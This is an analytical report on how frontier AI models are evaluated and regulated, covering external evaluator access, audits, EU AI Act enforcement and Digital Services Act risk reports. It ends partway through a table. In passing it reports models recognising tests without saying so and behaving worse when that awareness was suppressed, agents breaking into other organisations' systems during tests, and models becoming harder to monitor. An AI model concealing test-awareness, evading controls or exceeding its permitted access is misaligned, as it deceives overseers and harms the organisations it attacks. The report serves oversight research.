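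Evaluators with access to a model's internals can use them to study whether it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research recounts that some forms of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it said so. These methods can show that a reassuring result depended partly on the model recognising the test. They are much less suited to proving that a capability is absent, because researchers find only the representations they know how to look for.

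Developers can also argue that their safeguards are sufficient instead of claiming that a model is incapable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and argues that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. This seems the best reply for misuse, because a developer that assumes the worst about its model within a tier doesn't need to prove where in that tier the model's abilities end.

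But evaluators also have to test safeguards, and a reassuring result is again a series of failed attempts. If red-teamers fail to get past a filter in 300 independent attempts, the methods they used probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but somebody else may know a better method. The developer can at least monitor a filter in use and repair it after an attack. Filters on customers' requests are less relevant to a model that causes harm while the developer is using it internally.

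The safeguards argument also does not cover the next tier up. The same system card states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is still a claim about what they can't do. Anthropic likewise kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, its threshold for replacing rare expert talent in chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's exercise, the highest feasibility score for a report by a team using a model was 3 out of 10. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would catch a model crossing the threshold in advance, and asks what result would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic could answer that before it tests the next model. It still wouldn't have an upper bound on the model's capability, but a high score would be harder to explain away.

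## Who checks a developer's evaluations, and with what access?

A developer designs its own tests, interprets the results and earns money if it releases the model. Scientists don't agree on how to test for dangers, so a regulator can't just check that the developer used the accepted method. The developer can therefore use mediocre prompts, stop testing early or pick the more flattering of two defensible analyses, and each choice may look reasonable on its own. Outside evaluators can revisit those choices without having to meet a launch date. METR, for example, published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, not only the lowest.

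Outside evaluators help most when they test for dangerous capabilities differently from the developer. Suppose the developer's team has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous capability. If an outside team is just as good and its misses are unrelated to the developer's, the chance that both teams miss the capability is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If both teams use the same question set and miss the capability because the questions cover the wrong skills, the chance stays at 40%.

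Outside checking alone can't fix an invalid evaluation. An independent team that reran SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have got much the same scores as the developers, because the same faulty tests would have rejected the same correct solutions. Engineers found the faults by examining individual problems, which is a separate task from rerunning the benchmark.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of simply validating the developer's, and that they be responsible for protecting construct validity. This is the right demand, but it assumes that a better test exists or that somebody can build one. For harm that a model might cause autonomously, an auditor often has no better proxy than the developer. The auditor could still report that the evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion.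 A regulator could act on that finding, though it wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous.

### Access to the model, to information and to time

The EU's Code asks developers to give external evaluators appropriate access but leaves most of the details open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to supply them. They separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing, and they distinguish three depths of access to the model:

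- With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. They may also see the model's written reasoning, or get a version without safety training or with its filters switched off.
- With grey-box access, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal states in full, and fine-tune it towards an objective that they define themselves.

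Deeper access can make a low score more informative. Evaluators who can only read a model's answers need hundreds of failures in a row to show that it rarely succeeds. If the dangerous answer is a single word and evaluators can see the model's probabilities, one query may show how likely the model was to give that answer. Seeing the probabilities helps much less with an agent task that takes thousands of steps. Fine-tuning helps with both kinds of task because it can bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't.

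Testing a model with its safeguards switched off doesn't count as deep access in this scheme, because evaluators can do it with black-box access alone. AISI tested OpenAI's models this way, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Such testing rules out refusals as an explanation for a low score, but it doesn't let evaluators look inside the model for signs that it is holding back.

Information about the model covers its training data, its safeguards, how the developer deploys it, and the developer's own test results. Developers can disclose each in more or less detail. For test results, the minimum might be a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's 2025 attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. A fuller disclosure would include methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete reports and red-teaming transcripts. A transcript is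 far more useful to someone who doubts the test, since it can show, for example, that a model failed because a tool crashed, while an attestation would only confirm that two teams got similar scores.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing question sets and basic red-teaming, but they usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. But during a longer evaluation the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases.

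Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They match each level to a phrase in the Code, which accepts best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes as appropriate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
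| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The levels give developers and regulators a shared vocabulary, which they have lacked. But the match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and AL1 fits the Code poorly in at least one case. The Code expects evaluators to match what misusers could do, and fine-tuning requires grey-box access, so AL1 would be too little for a model that customers can fine-tune. The last entry in the table is also broader than it looks, because the Code expects the release of any model with systemic risk to depend on its risk assessment. That would make AL3 suitable for nearly all such models.

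The levels also share a weakness with AISI's tiers of testing. If the developer underestimates its model, outsiders get only the shallow access meant for a minor update and are less likely to notice the mistake.

### What evaluators get, and why developers hold back

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. That is about a quarter or less of the Code's 20 business days. They also found that access to models was inconsistent and that evaluators often could not verify what developers told them. Some evaluations had improved, with longer testing periods and access to the model's written reasoning.

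This evidence comes from models released in 2025 and covers only what developers and evaluators chose to publish. Government bodies have since obtained more access in some areas. CAISI, for example, often receives models with reduced safeguards. More broadly, Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers who grant more access do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what the evaluators publish. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a favourable outside assessment reflects a thorough search or a limited opportunity to look.

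Developers have several reasons to limit access, and the most serious is security. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a filter has information that an attacker would want. A version of the model without safety training would be useful to a criminal, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse it directly. Someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights.

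Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, including its size. Evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Staff time is another reason to limit access, since employees have to set it up securely, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release.

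Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems. Evaluators can use many grey-box and white-box tools through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. For sensitive documents, a developer can provide a reading room on its premises, accounts that expire automatically and a log of who opened what. Other industries already let outside inspectors work like this. Some newer technical methods are less ready. For example, secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which evaluators could run tests without seeing the secrets involved, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

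They also argue that developers often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh its costs. That doesn't follow, because those assessments have been fairly shallow, and developers who find them worthwhile might judge a month of white-box testing quite differently. A better commercial argument in the same paper is that evaluators with more time and information are less likely to *over*estimate a model's dangers, and a developer loses money when a false alarm delays a release.

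### How much an audit can assure

A team with white-box access to one model could still know nothing about how the company secures it, how staff use it or who decides to release it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

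AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

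By this standard, no audit available today could rule out serious deception. This is a problem for the White House accord, which relies on external auditors. They might find honest mistakes, but a company determined to hide a bad result probably could.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops holding. They reason that a change to the model or its software could make a conclusion misleading within days. This would suit an immature science, because if an audit relied on a benchmark that later proved faulty, the finding would expire without anyone having to prove the model unsafe.

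They warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and recommend a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, but they would also be subject to strict supervision.

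### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has started by asking who should count as a qualified evaluator. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, its staff proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that experts from 19 organisations took part. The AI Office wants evaluators to know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and to have the skills to run the tests. It also wants them to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

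The participants liked the proposal overall but raised questions and concerns. Among other things, they suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and how the AI Office would judge financial and managerial independence. The office replied at the workshop and in the written report, and said its views might change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to define because the field is small and evaluators gain experience by working with developers, who may pay for the work or supply the computing power it needs. If the AI Office disqualified evaluators for any such support, it might exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, but if it ignored the support, a developer could favour evaluators who depend on its next contract. The AI Office selected the workshop's participants partly for their record in evaluating models, so some of them were presumably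 commenting on criteria that would later apply to them, though their advice is still useful because few other people know the work.

Stricter criteria for who counts as "qualified" can also reduce outside testing, because a developer could more often truthfully say that it had found no qualified evaluator and use the Code's exemption. Scores could reduce this problem if the AI Office used them to compare candidates, since a developer would then have to explain why it preferred no evaluator to one with a middling score.

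The AI Office could learn something from a high score about the people who ran a test, but much less about the test itself. Skilled and independent evaluators can disagree about whether a virology quiz predicts laboratory success. But they are more likely than others to notice the problem, and they have less reason to keep quiet about it.

### Evaluators inside the company

A more ambitious approach is embedded evaluation, which gives qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals for an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists several earlier documents as examples, including a white paper by the research organisation GovAI, Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations, and a public letter from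 the AI Evaluator Forum with minimum conditions for embedding evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could follow up on weak tests in ways that a team with a week of access can't. If a coding score looked odd, they could ask the engineer who ran the test, read the logs and try again the following month. They could also learn what models do in ordinary work inside the company, if the developer shared its internal usage logs and incident records. A log of a model evading its controls is direct evidence about loss of control rather than a result from a proxy task, and the model is less likely to have treated the situation as a test.

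The same access would reveal much less about biological misuse. A developer's own staff don't normally try to make viruses, so its logs would contain few examples of what an attacker could achieve. Evaluators would still need laboratory trials or question sets. The AI Office lists this problem for possible discussion, asking which systemic risks embedded evaluations suit best and which systems they would be unlikely to assess adequately.

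Most of the AI Office's other questions are about the terms of the arrangement.

| Subject | Examples of what the AI Office is asking |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | Could evaluators get credit for confidential work? Should a regulator grade them? |
| Access | Should it include internal-only models, training data, and notice of new training methods? Should it be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term? |
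| Scope | How could evaluators widen an assessment once it is under way, and who would settle disputes? |
| Publication | May evaluators report what access the developer refused? On what grounds, and for how long, could the developer delay or redact a report? |
| Independence | Should individual evaluators rotate, or wait before moving between jobs? |

The answers on publication may matter most. An evaluator who spends six months inside a company but may publish only what the company approves could help it a good deal, while giving outsiders little reason to trust the result. A useful minimum would be a list of the access that the developer refused, which would reveal few secrets and help readers judge how far to trust the favourable findings. The AI Office also suggests that reports might indicate what the developer removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

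Embedding also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for a year may come to share the staff's assumptions about which tests are good enough, and some may hope the developer will hire them. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but each replacement would need time to learn the company's systems, and knowing those systems is the main advantage of being embedded.

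### From a question to a fine

Private evaluators have only the access that a developer grants them, whereas the European Commission can demand it through the AI Office. Mondaq and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describe how the Commission can increase the pressure:

1. **Request for information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and for anything else needed to show compliance. If the developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.
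2. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require the developer to take specific steps and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. **Fine for a breach.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

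The Commission can also fine a developer early in this process, since Article 101 covers misleading answers and obstruction of an evaluation. This is probably its most useful power while evaluation methods are in dispute. It would need only the correct number to fine a developer for misreporting how many days its evaluators had, whereas a fine for an inadequate biology test would require it to show what an adequate one looks like.

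An evaluation by the AI Office would be much harder. Legal powers can give its staff access to the model, but they would then face the same questions about elicitation and construct validity as other evaluators. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report a skipped or distorted test that no outside evaluator would see.

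### The first requests

The AI Office used these powers within weeks of their taking effect. Euractiv reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent the first requests that week, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August therefore can't be right. It may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She published it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

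Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

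If several developers fully answer the question about access, the AI Office will know more about current practice than any researcher who works from published reports. It could then base its view of "appropriate" access on what the most open developers already allow. The public will benefit only if the office publishes at least a summary of the answers.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents before they became public. The AI Office made formal requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which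 summarises a Euronews report. Punto Informatico presents the requests as a new step, taken on the scientific panel's advice. But they covered the same subjects as the August requests, so Virkkunen may have been describing those.

Some legal experts argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the AI Office would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If the experts are right, the AI Office may have the weakest access to models that a developer uses or tests internally but has not released, which is where embedded evaluators would be most useful.

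The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answer bears on how far evaluators can still rely on a model's written reasoning, one of the main things black-box access gives them.

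By the end of November, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. In an open letter, The Future Society and other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. Computing power is easier to verify because developers and regulators can count it in the same unit, whereas the AI Office would have to rerun a test to verify its result.

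## How can box-ticking be told from useful discipline?

Box-ticking is compliance that produces the required documents without changing a company's tests, safeguards or decisions. It is hard to spot from the documents alone, because a developer that takes its duties seriously and one that doesn't may both send the AI Office a long model report with the right headings. Readers will see the report's length as padding or care depending on whether they already trust developers. Anyone judging the duties should therefore choose criteria before looking at what developers did. Research on audits, employment law and factory safety offers a good basis for those criteria.

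### How compliance turns into paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that Britain was becoming an "audit society". People want assurance about things that are hard to observe, such as the quality of a hospital's care. An auditor who can't measure the care instead checks whether the hospital has a system for managing it and whether staff follow the system. The hospital then builds systems that produce good records for auditors, and a clean audit reassures people even though nobody has measured the care.

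Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. Staff might keep the audit apart from their real work, so that it changes nothing, or they might reshape their work around what auditors can check. The second danger is plausible for AI evaluations. Question sets are easier to document and repeat than open-ended red-teaming, so a developer that expects an inspection might prefer them even where red-teaming would find more.

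In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby acknowledges the extraordinary success of Power's 1994 paper but rejects its thesis. The mechanism Power describes could still operate in a single industry even if it never spread to a whole society.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, many of them by setting up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that these structures came to symbolise compliance, first within companies and eventually in court, where judges tended to infer from their mere presence that an employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates come to shape what it requires.

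The AI Office could make the same mistake. If its staff can't judge a biology test, they may treat a safety framework, a safety team and an evaluator's signed report as evidence that a risk is acceptable. They could also make this mistake if they based their idea of good testing mainly on what most developers already do.

Edelman's theory doesn't imply that symbolic structures are always useless. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her book on the subject, asks when they might be effective.

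### When it pays a company to look

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers part of an answer. It studies rules that require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them, but let the firms choose the methods. A regulator could instead prescribe a technology, which works when firms are alike and their methods stable, or require a result, which works when it can measure results cheaply. Planning duties are best justified where neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to be such a case, since nobody can directly measure how much a model raises the risk of a catastrophe, and the technology changes within months.

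But these duties work only if firms have a reason to plan properly. Coglianese and Lazer describe a firm's incentives with four quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning.
- M is the firm's own payoff from carrying out the plan, which it learns only by planning.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for making a plan and not carrying it out.

A firm first decides whether to plan at all, based on what it expects to find. Once it has a plan, it will carry it out if the penalty, M, is greater than −P2, so it will carry out a plan that loses money only if the penalty is larger than the loss.

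Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save a firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, with all the benefit going to the public. The firm then expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it would prefer not to plan.

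If a developer finds an unacceptable risk in its model, the EU's Code requires it to add safeguards or hold the model back, either of which may be expensive. The more expensive a bad result would be, the more reason the developer has not to test thoroughly. A duty to act on results therefore needs an enforceable duty to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators will usually have to enforce both, and warn that firms will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator can't evaluate the planning.

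Box-ticking can be hard to tell from useful discipline, as American meat and poultry regulation shows. Since the late 1990s, plants have had to identify hazards at each stage of production, set limits at critical points and monitor them. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, 44 had significant violations, mostly because their hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was good.

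Even so, the share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. This suggests that a planning duty can do some good even when most firms comply badly. But Coglianese and Lazer had only before-and-after figures, with no control for other causes. The department had also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so the planning duty can't be credited with the whole fall. The limits and the sampling let the department check results without relying on any firm's plan. The AI Office has no comparable check for catastrophic risks.

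### Four tests

Without a direct measure of harm, an observer has to look for changes in what the company does. Looking for danger and acting on it are separate steps with separate incentives, so each needs its own test. A company can also find a hazard and not record it, because it has little reason to write down one that an inspector would miss. The auditors Power studied and the judges Edelman studied were satisfied by the form of compliance, so it also matters whether anyone else can show that a claim is wrong.

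| Test | Good evidence | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run new tests? | It examined a danger, or a stage of development, that it had previously ignored | An old test under a new heading, or a batch of cheap question sets |
| Did it report bad results? | It disclosed a specific finding that weakened its case for release | A general warning, or an alarming result that advertises how powerful the model is |
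| Did results change decisions? | It delayed, restricted or altered a model because of a result, at some cost to itself | A delay with commercial causes that the company describes as caution |
| Could outsiders find errors? | Somebody independent found a mistake and the developer had to respond | Hundreds of pages without the data needed to check them, or an audit of procedures alone |

A developer can fail some of these tests for innocent reasons. It may report no bad results because its model is safe, and it may never delay a release because its staff fixed the problems during training. Giving outsiders access to the raw results helps settle such cases, because they can check whether the developer omitted or altered any. They can also catch invented results, which toxicology regulators have seen in cases of laboratory fraud.

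Even a clear pass doesn't show that the law caused the change. A developer might add a cyber test because a customer asked for it or because a rival's model carried out a cyberattack. The most useful comparisons are between the same developer's practice before and after a duty began, and between developers under the duty and those outside it. Changes that cost money and no customer wanted are the most convincing evidence of the law's effect, because the developer had little other reason to make them.

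### Three rounds of reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already tried a similar duty on online platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess their systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health. They must then reduce these risks and have an independent auditor check their compliance. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) write in *Doing Audits Right?* that a platform with a negative audit must take corrective measures, document them and undergo another evaluation. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI now has duties under both laws.

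The DSA and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. The AI Act defines the term, whereas the DSA, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out, lists examples without a single definition and selects companies by their number of users. Auditing is also easier under the DSA because most of the harm is already happening and auditors can sample it, which they cannot do for AI-assisted pandemics. Sekwenz and colleagues explain that a sample taken before moderation shows what people upload, while one taken afterwards shows what the platform missed. They studied the first round of reports and argue that audits should rest on such spot checks.

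Methods are still unsettled. *Click, Branch, Audit*, a September 2026 paper, proposes a decision-tree toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights, almost two years after platforms published their first reports.

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: use by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Specific guidance seems to have changed what companies examine, though adding a risk to a list takes much less work than measuring it.

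Some companies disclosed unflattering facts. Meta reported that almost 60 fraudulent pages had bought more than 570 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in early 2025, and that the advertisements got nearly a million views. Its evidence came from Maldita, an outside fact-checker that works in Spanish. Other disclosures were less informative. X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly described images made elsewhere, although it was under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but this figure can't show how well the labelling works because it was unclear how many AI-generated videos TikTok had failed to label.

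The clearest case of an auditor finding a company non-compliant is Pornhub, which refused to verify users' ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI also contradicted AliExpress, which had rated fraud on its marketplace as "very low". The auditor found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products were effective enough.

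Power's theory would not have predicted such audits. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classifies DSA audits as second-party audits because the platforms commission them, and Coglianese and Lazer expected such auditors to be somewhat lenient. FTI nevertheless challenged its clients on the substance. But Pornhub had already received one such rating and still didn't introduce the checks. This case passes the test of whether outsiders can find errors but fails the test of whether findings change decisions.

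Other auditors declined to judge the most contested subjects. KPMG didn't assess how TikTok protects minors, because regulators were investigating that. Deloitte left out seven potential risks at Shein for the same reason, saying it couldn't get all the relevant information about the Commission's proceedings. This is understandable, but readers then learn least about the areas where regulators have the strongest suspicions. An auditor hired under the White House accord could make the same exception for a developer that the EU is investigating.

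Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document with 45% fewer pages, and the shorter report may be better. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to see whether a risk has grown since the previous year. AI developers would cause the same problem if they redefined their risk tiers between models.

The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, without having to judge the quality of a risk assessment. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, it objected to misleading "verified" badges, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a badge. A regulator can prove such facts without settling what a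 good risk assessment looks like. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid to Call It a Win*, adds that the Commission relied on several packages of evidence from civil society groups, which again shows the value of outsiders who can check a company's claims.

In *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (February 2026), Scott found it hard to name meaningful improvements for users since early 2024. He also thought the DSA should have years to prove itself, and blamed some of the delay on national governments that were slow to empower their regulators. The annual reports can't settle whether users are safer, because they only show how companies perform against the listed risks. So far the DSA has been better at making disagreements public than at resolving them.

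### Who decides what is good enough?

Critics of the frontier AI duties say that developers grade themselves by their own criteria. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could do the task. This choice is cautious, and Zhang and colleagues made the opposite one in their virology baseline. But OpenAI was not required to present it as a choice about which error is worse. Martino Lena argues that better science would not remove this kind of discretion, because no experiment can settle what "harmful" means. Uuk reported an open letter in which civil society groups also object to relying on developers' own declarations.

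Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* makes the opposite criticism, that the Code gives the AI Office too much power, citing 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of the third draft. If a developer runs 100 copies of a model on a dangerous task and six succeed, should it pause training, or should it pause only if 60 succeed? The article predicts that longer and more expensive tests could eventually halt training, and warns that officials will be as overcautious as, in its view, they have been about radiation from nuclear power.

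Some critics think that vague wording leaves the decision to developers, and others think it leaves the decision to officials. Both can be right, because the developer decides first and the AI Office can overrule it afterwards. In practice, the balance depends on whether the office has the staff and evidence to reject a developer's justification. Publicly, the office had only asked questions by the end of November 2026, so the critics who worry about developers describe the present better. The final Code defines "appropriate" more tightly than the magazine feared.

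Some negotiators of the AI Act defend the duties. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) wrote with other negotiators that assessing and mitigating systemic risks must be mandatory, and urged the commissioner to reject any Code that failed to reflect the Act's core principles. The groups behind the open letter also want full enforcement, although they complain about self-declarations.

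Coglianese and Lazer give the best argument for why such duties might help even when methods are weak, though they wrote about factories and food plants. A company that must analyse its hazards has to hire people who understand them and give those people time and money. They may then find improvements that the company is glad to make. A Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities reported completing at least some of the projects.

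Written claims also give regulators something to hold a company to. When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after the summer's incidents, it could compare their answers with what they had written earlier. California can fine a company for false statements about catastrophic risk only if the company has made a statement that someone can show to be false.

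The Massachusetts result comes from firms' own reports, and it probably depended on the money that firms often save by using fewer chemicals. Developers have a similar interest in fixing a model that attacks other companies. They have much less interest in delaying a profitable model that might help a stranger make a weapon, because they would bear the cost while the public got most of the benefit. New staff and records are therefore more likely to lead to inexpensive fixes than to costly delays. Liability can also backfire, since a company may avoid writing down a danger if others could later use the record against it.

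The critics' argument also has a weakness. Martino Lena notes that she took her examples from public documents, so disclosure gave her something to contest even though OpenAI had chosen the criteria. But OpenAI was publishing system cards before the AI Act's duties began, so little of the credit for the practice belongs to the Act. The Pornhub case also suggests that a company can lose the argument in public and still keep its policy unless a regulator is willing to penalize it.

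## How did developers' evaluation practice change once duties applied?

Leading developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities and published some of the results before any law required it. The EU's duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. For models already on the market, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. California's duties began on 1 January 2026. The fullest comparison of companies' tests ends in June 2026, so it shows what developers did while the duties applied but before the Commission could fine them for noncompliance.

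### What developers did before

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks on nine elements. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. All three set capability thresholds and included plans for evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. The December 2025 edition covered twelve frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, but only seven committed to evaluations of that kind. Those seven include the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so four of the nine other companies made the commitment.

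The legal duties explain little of this growth. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties began, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR's count is also based on what companies write, which may differ from what they do.

Early test reports were uneven. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and ran the public LAB-Bench questions. But *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually failed to explain why a model was safe when its results often looked strong. At the time, OpenAI still described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs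 actually measure the risk* compared biological tests at eight developers and found that the most common were publicly described benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached the top of the scale.

### What appeared and what disappeared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of newer tests. The institute's staff read nine companies' public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies using their own weights, so the tables of evidence are more useful here than the grades. "Not mentioned" in these tables means that the staff found no public statement, and a company may still have run the test.

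*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of safety frameworks sentence by sentence. Together with the institute's tables, it shows what three leading developers changed.

| Developer | Appeared | Disappeared | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A framework for EU and Californian duties; details of which tests used low-refusal models | Controlled uplift trials; a firm commitment to enable external research and government access | Possibly manipulation tests, if OpenAI reports them only to the AI Office |
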